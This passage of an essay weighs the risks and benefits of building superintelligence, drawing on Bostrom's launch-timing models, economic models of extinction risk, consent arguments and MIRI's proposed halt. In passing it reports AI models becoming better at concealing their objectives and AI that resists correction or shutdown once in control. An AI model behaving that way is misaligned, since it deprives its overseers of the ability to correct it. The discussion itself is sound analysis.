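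Other evidence suggests that customers choose AI models for their usefulness. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a 2026 survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Their leading measures of success were higher productivity, at 55 percent, and lower costs, at 51 percent, though buyers may take a certain level of safety for granted. When Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to customers preferring rivals' models.

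Investors also put money into AI that its own developer calls dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the company's models have become better at concealing their objectives. The filing also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz thinks it still understates the danger. Years before the filing, one reader of the anti-safety argument objected in the forum thread *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* that people were rushing ahead without any promising method of alignment.

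A commitment to safety can attract money to a company, but it can also drive customers away. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports a warning in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Those losses may not happen, and investors may admire the refusal.

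Safety is difficult to separate completely from usefulness. Sterri and Skjelbred note that some alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and more reliable as a product. Sterri and Skjelbred add that investors will stop paying for stronger AI unless they expect to profit from it. If so, a safety technique can speed up development by improving the product, even if no investor cares about safety.

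The funding argument is thus more convincing for useful products than for apparent safety, which makes it a more serious problem for cures than for the safety measures Cappelen and colleagues had in mind. A test that stops an AI system from crashing a power grid may attract no attention, while an AI system that cured a major disease would be one of the most valuable products in history.

The evidence that more money would speed up development is less direct. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, so another investor might not change its pace soon. But the company had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, in which case extra computing power might speed up progress more than it did in the past. One company's finances can't show how fast AI would have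 developed with less money.

In the worked example, developing AI only about 0.3 percent faster for five years would bring the catastrophe forward by 5.6 days. Suppose, again for illustration, that the industry spends $500 billion a year on developing stronger AI, and that 10 percent more spending makes progress 1 percent faster. An extra $15 billion a year would then cancel the benefit of preventing 10 million deaths a year. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and an AI system that saved so many lives could well attract more than $15 billion a year. If extra money had only a tenth of the assumed effect, canceling the benefit would take about $150 billion a year.

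These assumptions imply a limit of about $1,500 paid to the developer for each life saved. A hospital that saved 100 people a year with AI and paid the developer $100,000 would do more good than harm, even if the developer spent the whole fee on building stronger systems. If the hospital paid $1 million, the harm would outweigh the good. A hospital that ran a free model on its own computers would add almost nothing to the developer's budget, so it could save people while barely shortening everyone else's remaining time.

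## The case for accepting the risk without assuming doom

Some people think humanity could still avoid an AI catastrophe but would accept a high risk of one, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. If so, people might live longer on average by accepting a large risk that superintelligence kills everyone than by never building it.

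He counts only people now alive and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

### Surgery with a 97 percent risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient who declines the operation may live several more months while facing a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day, and those risks add up.

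The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people now alive have 40 years left on average. This is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, which is 73 years, and the median age, which is a little over 30. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy whenever

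(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, the average is 42 years, from a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years and a 97 percent chance of none.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it, and weights for the quality of life, q₀ before and q₁ after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

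If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing, and cures for a few major diseases would support only a much lower threshold.

The 97 percent threshold also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom works out other results with a discount rate of 3 percent, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Putting that rate into his formulas cuts the threshold to 44 percent, because the 1,400 years count as only about 33 and the 40 years as about 18. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 72 percent.

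Risk aversion lowers the threshold again. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. With the risk aversion Bostrom takes from studies of health decisions, the threshold is 61 percent, which is still a very high risk but far below 97 percent.

### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after making it safer. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year. At 10 percent a year, for example, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die while they wait. In Bostrom's model, it is best to launch once further waiting would cost as much through ordinary deaths as it would gain through safety. Without discounting, that point comes when the risk has fallen to

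(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% or less | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | 36 years |
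| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and more people die before the launch. The longest waits are justified between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

Discounting lengthens the wait in this model, because people lose less by postponing the distant years. Bostrom writes that it rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best wait from none to 29 years. Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

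The better life would be after a successful launch, the shorter the best wait, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good that life would be.

Safety will probably improve at an uneven rate. Bostrom expects rapid progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the real system and use it to help with the research. Progress would later slow as they solved the easier problems. He therefore advises building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

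During the pause, developers could test the system to decide when to launch it. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass four tests out of five, so developers could not distinguish it from one with a 10 percent risk after a few passes. They could still identify the most dangerous systems from repeated failures.

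The advice assumes that developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it. A pause at that stage might also come too late if rivals are about to release their own systems, as in Kokotajlo's example of a confined superhuman AI. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone.

Medical progress would also change the best date to launch superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence. Most people now alive could still expect to see the launch, because the wait would carry less risk of death than ten years at today's death rates. If weaker AI could produce a treatment for ageing, that would therefore be a reason to postpone superintelligence.

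### What changes when doom is nearly certain

Bostrom's argument weakens as the chance of catastrophe rises. In the simple model, people would have 40 more years without superintelligence. Launching it gives them an average of 700 years at a risk of 50 percent, 140 years at 90 percent, 14 years at 99 percent and none if catastrophe is certain. Bostrom accepts that never launching is best if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes little or no progress.

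The argument for taking AI's benefits is strongest when catastrophe is unavoidable, because those benefits come before the catastrophe and taking them can no longer reduce humanity's chance of survival. The 1,400 years, by contrast, begin only after superintelligence has turned out well.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different decisions. Never launching superintelligence is an option only if people can stop everyone from launching it, which they cannot do if catastrophe is unavoidable. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can oppose building it and still take a cancer drug designed by an existing AI system. But a developer who puts the risk at 99 percent, and expects no progress on safety, is offering people an average of 14 more years of life in exchange for the 40 they could otherwise expect.

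### Money, medicine and the risk worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but if it is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling however much people consume.

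In the first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a person's yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and once it reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, they should stop using the AI.

With a coefficient of 1, people would use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With a coefficient of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, people should stop once a year of life is worth five times consumption. It is already worth six times consumption, so they should not use the AI at all, even with a coefficient of 1.

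A second model treats extinction as a single risk at the moment when people adopt AI, and allows for better medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for three possible results of success:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
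|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the coefficient is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk. But halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, is worth a risk of more than 25 percent. Longer life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does, and it directly offsets the risk of death.

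The figure of about 25 percent comes from a short calculation. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and a 1 percent death rate brings the total discount rate to 2 percent. A constant stream of years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate lowers the total rate to 1.5 percent and raises the value to about 67 years. That gain is worth up to a 25 percent risk of losing everything, and growth raises the limit a little. With Bostrom's much lower death rate, the same calculation gives 46 percent, so Jones and Bostrom differ less than their headline figures suggest.

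With a coefficient of 2 and unlimited consumption, placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

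These results assume that people would never halve the death rate without taking the risk. If ordinary medicine would do the same a century later, most of the future generations in the calculation would have long lives anyway, and AI's only benefit would be halving the death rate sooner. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can't reduce the risk any further.

### Extinction that comes later

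Jones and Bostrom both assume that a launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that brings rapid growth for a time and then causes extinction. For example, an AI might start out with goals compatible with human ones but resist correction when circumstances change. Or pollution and other side effects of growth might build up until they become lethal.

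The study models a planner who acts for all of humanity and can refuse to develop AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the main example, AI raises this to 30 percent, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. If AI were certain to lead to extinction, the planner would accept it only if humanity had at least 196 years left. The required time would fall to 42 years with a coefficient of 1 and to 20 years with 0.7.

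The wait is so long because the planner gives up the whole future after that date. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.3 percent of the future's total value, so the extra wealth by then is enough to compensate for losing it.

In this case, as in the doomed trajectory, people receive benefits first and then certainly die, but here the planner can save humanity by refusing AI. If extinction would instead come on the same date with or without AI, the faster growth would be a pure gain, however soon that date was.

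In the main example, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction, which the text misprints as 0.0028 percent. If extinction would come 50 years after AI takes control, the limit rises to about 1.2 percent. For a danger that grows with consumption, the yearly risk must never exceed about 1 in 11,000.

These limits are much stricter than those in Jones's model, and the main reason seems to be that the study puts a much higher value on a year of life. The study's results suggest that it sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. In the main example, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million for each year of life. Few people's choices suggest that they value their lives so highly. The study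 also counts only consumption as a benefit of AI and leaves out longer lives, which made the largest difference to Jones's results.

### Killing 97 people to extend the lives of three

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Bostrom similarly says in a footnote that the probability of doom could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies.

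One reader of his paper applied this reasoning to a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The survivors would have about 344 billion life-years in total, compared with 328 billion for everyone if nobody launched it. Judged by average life expectancy, launching it would be the better choice, but almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

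The reader added that, for anyone who cares at all about future generations, a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97 percent of people, because the survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild. A person who accepts Bostrom's gamble should therefore find the killing at least as acceptable.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, and he says in his paper that the analysis alone supports no particular policy. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the results are equally good. Finally, the lottery would leave some people with 1,400 years and others with nothing, and many people object to unequal results as well as unequal chances.

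The later models reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. The same reasoning would allow a superintelligence to kill 32 percent of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

The difference between killing people and letting technology advance is a better answer, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to launch, because a developer who launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. If it is wrong to kill people without their consent to benefit others, it may also be wrong to expose them to a high risk of death without their consent. The objection shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a risk, though it does not show that every risk is unacceptable.

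### Old and young

Even if everyone cared only about living as long as possible, they would disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is 48 percent. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should prefer to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. The first person would have about a 28 percent chance of being alive by then.

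People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date. He thinks concern for family makes little difference overall, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

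On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. This would favour a later launch, because the old would gain little from an early one and the young could lose the decades they still expect. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that old age seems less valuable only because it usually brings illness and loss. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether a person's nine hundredth year would be worth as much as their thirtieth.

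### Consent and future generations

If people's interests conflict, somebody has to decide whose prevail. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous system has asked almost none of the people it could kill.

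In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Patients can refuse an operation, but Häggström accepts that this rule cannot apply directly to AI, since giving everyone a veto would block any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, with elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

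A defender of an early launch could answer that people have not consented to waiting either. More than 60 million people die each year, and some of them would gladly take the risk. But a majority that chose to wait could change its mind the following year, whereas nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone. People who would die before the majority changed its mind have the strongest complaint against waiting.

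Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume. He guesses, without citing a survey, that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter", at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI system separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

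The people who decide whether to deploy the most powerful AI systems may be unusually willing to take risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that they will probably be a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, and that competition may push them to go ahead. A calculation based on average preferences would then poorly predict what happens.

Häggström's other main objection is that leaving out future generations also leaves out something present people care about, since many of them want humanity to continue after them. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one, since Bostrom can say that he was only exploring the person-affecting view. Bostrom has said that he does not regard this view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is worth working out separately. He has also argued that governments spend far more on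 their present citizens than on the distant future.

People can value the distant future less than their own lives and still prefer to wait for a much safer launch. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In Bostrom's model without discounting, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would reduce the risk from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

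### Whether extinction by AI is a special kind of loss

In an earlier essay taking the impersonal view, Bostrom estimated that humanity could eventually support more than 10²³ lives by settling space, which would make even a tiny reduction in extinction risk worth more than saving billions of people now. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) replies that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that destroyed humanity would probably survive and could build its own civilization. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligent life from Earth could still spread through space.

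If Barnett is right, the choice again mainly affects people now alive, who would both face the risk and receive the benefits. The impersonal and person-affecting views would then nearly agree, even if humanity still had a good chance of survival. Barnett adds that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure ageing.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one. Both judgements make sense if we count only deaths among people now alive. A ten-point reduction would prevent about 820 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die in a year. A one-point reduction would prevent about 82 million, while about 620 million people die in a decade. If AI could otherwise prevent every death, a year's delay would break even at a reduction of about three quarters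 of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only some deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough.

The replacement argument depends on whether an AI civilization would be worth having. If AI systems had no conscious experiences, they might fill the universe with activity that benefited nobody. Barnett thinks this worry wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce minds that matter. But even conscious AIs might have goals that most people would find worthless or horrifying. One reader of his essay also said he cared whether the minds that replaced humanity would suffer. People who want humanity in particular to continue would find little comfort in the argument either.

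Barnett's second reason to doubt that the distant future should decide the matter is that nobody can predict it. To justify a delay by its effects over millions of years, someone would have to show that it permanently improves the future and doesn't just postpone AI. This is a serious problem for arguments that depend on very large numbers of future lives. It is less of a problem for someone who simply wants humanity to survive this century, because that requires a much shorter forecast.

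Barnett also thinks that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. His examples are planes, lifts and anaesthetics, which became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. One reader replied that people learn from a new technology more easily when it spreads gradually, which counts against speeding it up. A greater problem is that nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, as people can after a plane crash. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that alignment has to succeed at the first critical attempt, because an AI that had taken control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Barnett's examples therefore support wider use only of AI systems that people can still correct.

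## The case for forgoing the benefits while doom can be averted

Some of the people most pessimistic about AI want to give up much of what it could offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone and conclude that nobody should build it. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose president is Soares, have drafted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development.

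### Doom on one condition

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims only that catastrophe will follow if somebody builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's, not that catastrophe is inevitable. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, notes that the world has avoided large-scale nuclear war for more than eighty years since the invention of the atomic bomb, and suggests that another eighty years before superintelligence might be enough.

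A single figure for p(doom) may not show whether doom can be averted. Suppose one person is sure that somebody will build superintelligence and gives it a 94 percent chance of killing everyone. Another person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that governments will stop anyone from building it, but a 99 percent chance that it will kill everyone if it is built. Both have a p(doom) of about 94 percent. The first sees no point in a ban, but the second thinks that raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point would lower p(doom) by almost as much. The second person therefore has more reason to give up benefits that make a ban harder to achieve.

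Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that those benefits exist. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they write that AI brings wealth and power until it crosses an unknown threshold and kills everyone. They compare AI companies to owners of nuclear power plants who earn more the further they enrich their uranium, but whose plants will ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment.

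Suppose the unknown threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 improvements in AI. The next improvement then has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If the world's 8.2 billion people would otherwise live 35 more years on average, the expected loss is about 14 billion life-years. An improvement that saved 50 million people and gave each of them 35 more years would add only 1.75 billion life-years. If everyone knew that the threshold was further off, the same improvement would be well worth having.

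A review in Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis depends on three questions their book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. But MIRI's case for a halt does not require near-certainty of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

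But a nuclear plant provides only electricity, while Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would prevent most deaths. In his simplest model, launching is the better choice at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk that low needs another reason to support a halt, such as concern for future generations or a belief that a short delay would make the launch much safer.

### Planning for the cases in which people can still act

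Suppose someone thinks the point of no return has probably passed. Restraint can avert the catastrophe only if that point has not passed, which suggests planning for that possibility even if it is improbable.

The suggestion needs a correction, because giving up a cure costs lives in every case. Let q be the probability that people can still avert the catastrophe, d the amount by which restraint would then reduce its probability, V the value of averting it, and B the benefits forgone. Restraint is worthwhile if

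q × d × V > B.

Cases where catastrophe can't be avoided add nothing to the left side, but B still includes the life-years lost by patients who go without a cure in those cases. In the earlier example, B was 125 million life-years and V was 287 billion, so q × d must exceed about 1 in 2,300.

| Chance that people can still avert the catastrophe | Reduction in risk needed in those cases |
|---|---|
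| 100% | 0.044 points |
| 10% | 0.44 points |
| 1% | 4.4 points |
| 0.1% | 44 points |
| Below 0.04% | No reduction is enough |

A person who is 99 percent sure that the world is doomed should therefore still forgo these benefits if doing so would cut the risk by more than 4.4 percentage points in the 1 percent of cases where doom can be averted. A worldwide halt to AI development could plausibly reduce the risk that much, but a boycott of AI medicine probably could not if developers were still free to build superintelligence.

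The essay *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defends planning for improbable cases with an example from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win her the game, known as her "outs", and plan for drawing one of them rather than try to limit her losses. This works in a card game because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. But a catastrophe after ten years of cures is better than one after ten years without them, so people have some reason to limit their losses as well as play to their outs.

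Readers of the essay pointed out that a card player can often work out which cards would save her hand, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways humanity might survive. People who overlook some of those ways may take desperate measures that rule them out. This is a reason to prefer reversible actions. Humanity can forgo a technology and adopt it later, although that would be too late for patients who die in the meantime. It may not be able to undo the release of a superintelligence.

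### Death with dignity

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was a joke, but most of the post was serious. He assumed that humanity would very probably not survive AI, but recommended that people keep trying to raise the chance of survival rather than accept death. He measured dignity by how much they raised that chance.

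The unit is the logarithm of the odds of survival, meaning the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Doubling the odds earns one point, so raising the chance of survival from 0.001 to 0.002 percent earns as much as raising it from 33 to 50 percent. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that would keep people motivated when the chance of survival rounds to zero before and after their efforts.

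This scale is a poor guide to how many cures to give up. If survival is worth 287 billion life-years, the first improvement is worth about 3 million and the second about 48 billion. The cures in the earlier example are worth 125 million life-years, far more than the first improvement but far less than the second. On the impersonal view, even the first improvement could outweigh the cures.

Yudkowsky also warned against pretending that the odds are better than they are. Some people reason that everyone will die anyway if their plan fails, so they may as well assume it will work. They seldom stop at one such assumption. Three independent assumptions that each have a 10 percent chance of being true have only a one in a thousand chance of all being true. People who make them prepare for a world that almost certainly does not exist, and may miss an unexpected opportunity in the real one.

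Planning for the cases where catastrophe can be averted doesn't require this mistake, because a person can give a case some weight without believing it is true. Someone who thinks q is 1 percent but acts as if it were 100 percent would give up cures for a reduction of 0.044 points as if it were a hundred times larger. Rounding 1 percent down to zero is also a mistake, because it would lead the same person to reject a halt that could prevent the catastrophe in every case where prevention is possible.

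MIRI changed its own plans after the post. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems "before it is too late". Anyone who had taken the post's despair in 2022 as permission to build advanced AI would have made this plan harder to carry out.

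### Stopping the climb

In the climbing example, the onlooker can either hand over the chalk or withhold it. The reader who complained that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked a halt was pointing to a third option. The onlooker could ask the climber to stop on a ledge four feet up, where a fall would do little harm and she might not fall at all. A halt therefore casts doubt on the premise that failure is certain.

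People who halt AI development can keep the systems they already have. They would then give up only the additional benefits of stronger systems, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI altogether.

A person can accept much of the argument against AI safety research and still support a halt to AI development. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that safety research makes the danger possible, and concludes that developers everywhere should pause work on new frontier models. Yampolskiy, who has debated the question with the article's author, thinks that imperfect safety work may be better than none.

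It would be difficult to hold AI at a fixed level of ability. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After ten years at that rate, one chip could do what had required 59,000. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

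### What a halt would leave in use

MIRI's draft agreement limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the training and may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempt |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best available in August 2025, took about three times the upper limit. People could keep using it and other existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

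The full draft of the agreement (2025) would let a technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above the upper limit, but the United States or China could veto an exemption. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the book's online supplement, would instead require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

Researchers could therefore still build specialised medical models. People would lose new general-purpose systems and any cures that only those systems could find. Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, describes the proposal as a halt to "pushing the frontier of general AI capabilities". Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year without a halt, and existing and specialised systems could prevent 4 million of them. The halt would then result in 6 million more deaths a year, and to be justified it would need to reduce the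 risk by about 0.026 points instead of 0.044.

In practice, the exemptions might preserve less than this. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI. A model that designs drugs for many diseases might look much like a general model. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off, even if they were running a harmless medical program. The draft also allows limits on chip production, which could restrict how many patients existing models serve.

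Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people use it. A later halt would leave stronger models in use, but waiting for one more generation of benefits could reduce what a halt can safely leave in use.

Barnett and Scher (2025), who support a halt, acknowledge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI's benefits would arrive more slowly under one. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who argues against delaying AI.) They still prefer a halt because they judge the risk of losing control of AI to be low under it, and high if the United States races ahead or governments leave companies mostly alone. MIRI's proposed agreement would last until alignment research had a record of success over several years, which might take decades.

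Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a less drastic "verified slowdown," in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces (Axios' *First look*, 2026). This plan would give up fewer benefits, but it would still end in superintelligence. It would therefore satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares only if the slower pace gave researchers time to solve alignment first.

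### If others would build it anyway

A developer who expects catastrophe may answer that rivals will cause it anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops advanced models, has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him.

An old objection to this excuse uses the example of a firing squad of five, in which each bullet is enough to kill the prisoner. Every shooter can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If that excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for a death that five people caused. On this view, a company that helps build a lethal superintelligence does wrong even if four others would have built it anyway.

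The best reply considers what the victim would want. Suppose another shooter will replace anyone who refuses, and one shooter can get the prisoner medicine for his last month by staying. The prisoner might ask him to stay. Similarly, if catastrophe is certain, people may gain from a developer who provides cures first, and lose nothing if that developer takes part. By refusing, the developer would keep a clean conscience but deny patients those cures.

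The reply still depends on the independence condition. It also assumes that the victims would agree, and Häggström objects that AI companies have asked almost none of them. A hospital that uses an existing system is in a better position than the developer because it is not one of the shooters.

What rivals will do may also depend on what they expect of each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one of them is, and how much the winner would gain. There are four possibilities:

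- **Safe Harmony:** both states prefer to pause.
- **Preemption:** racing is the only stable outcome, typically because the rivals are level and each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In the Trust case, "they will build it anyway" may be true only because each side believes it of the other. A state that joins the race for this reason helps make the claim true. It could instead offer to stop if its rival does, and accept inspections to prove that it has stopped. In the Preemption case, such an offer would fail unless something first changed the rivals' fears or how much they could gain by winning.

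### Deaths during a delay

Many people now alive would die before the end of a long halt. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 61 percent of people alive today would survive a twenty-year halt, and 14 percent would survive an eighty-year one.

His formula can show when a halt is still worth these deaths. Suppose it makes superintelligence much safer, so that the launch at the end carries a risk of only 1 percent. Without discounting, and counting only people now alive, the results are:

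| Length of the halt | Average remaining life | The halt beats an immediate launch if today's risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,228 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 856 years | 39% |
| 80 years | 222 years | 84% |

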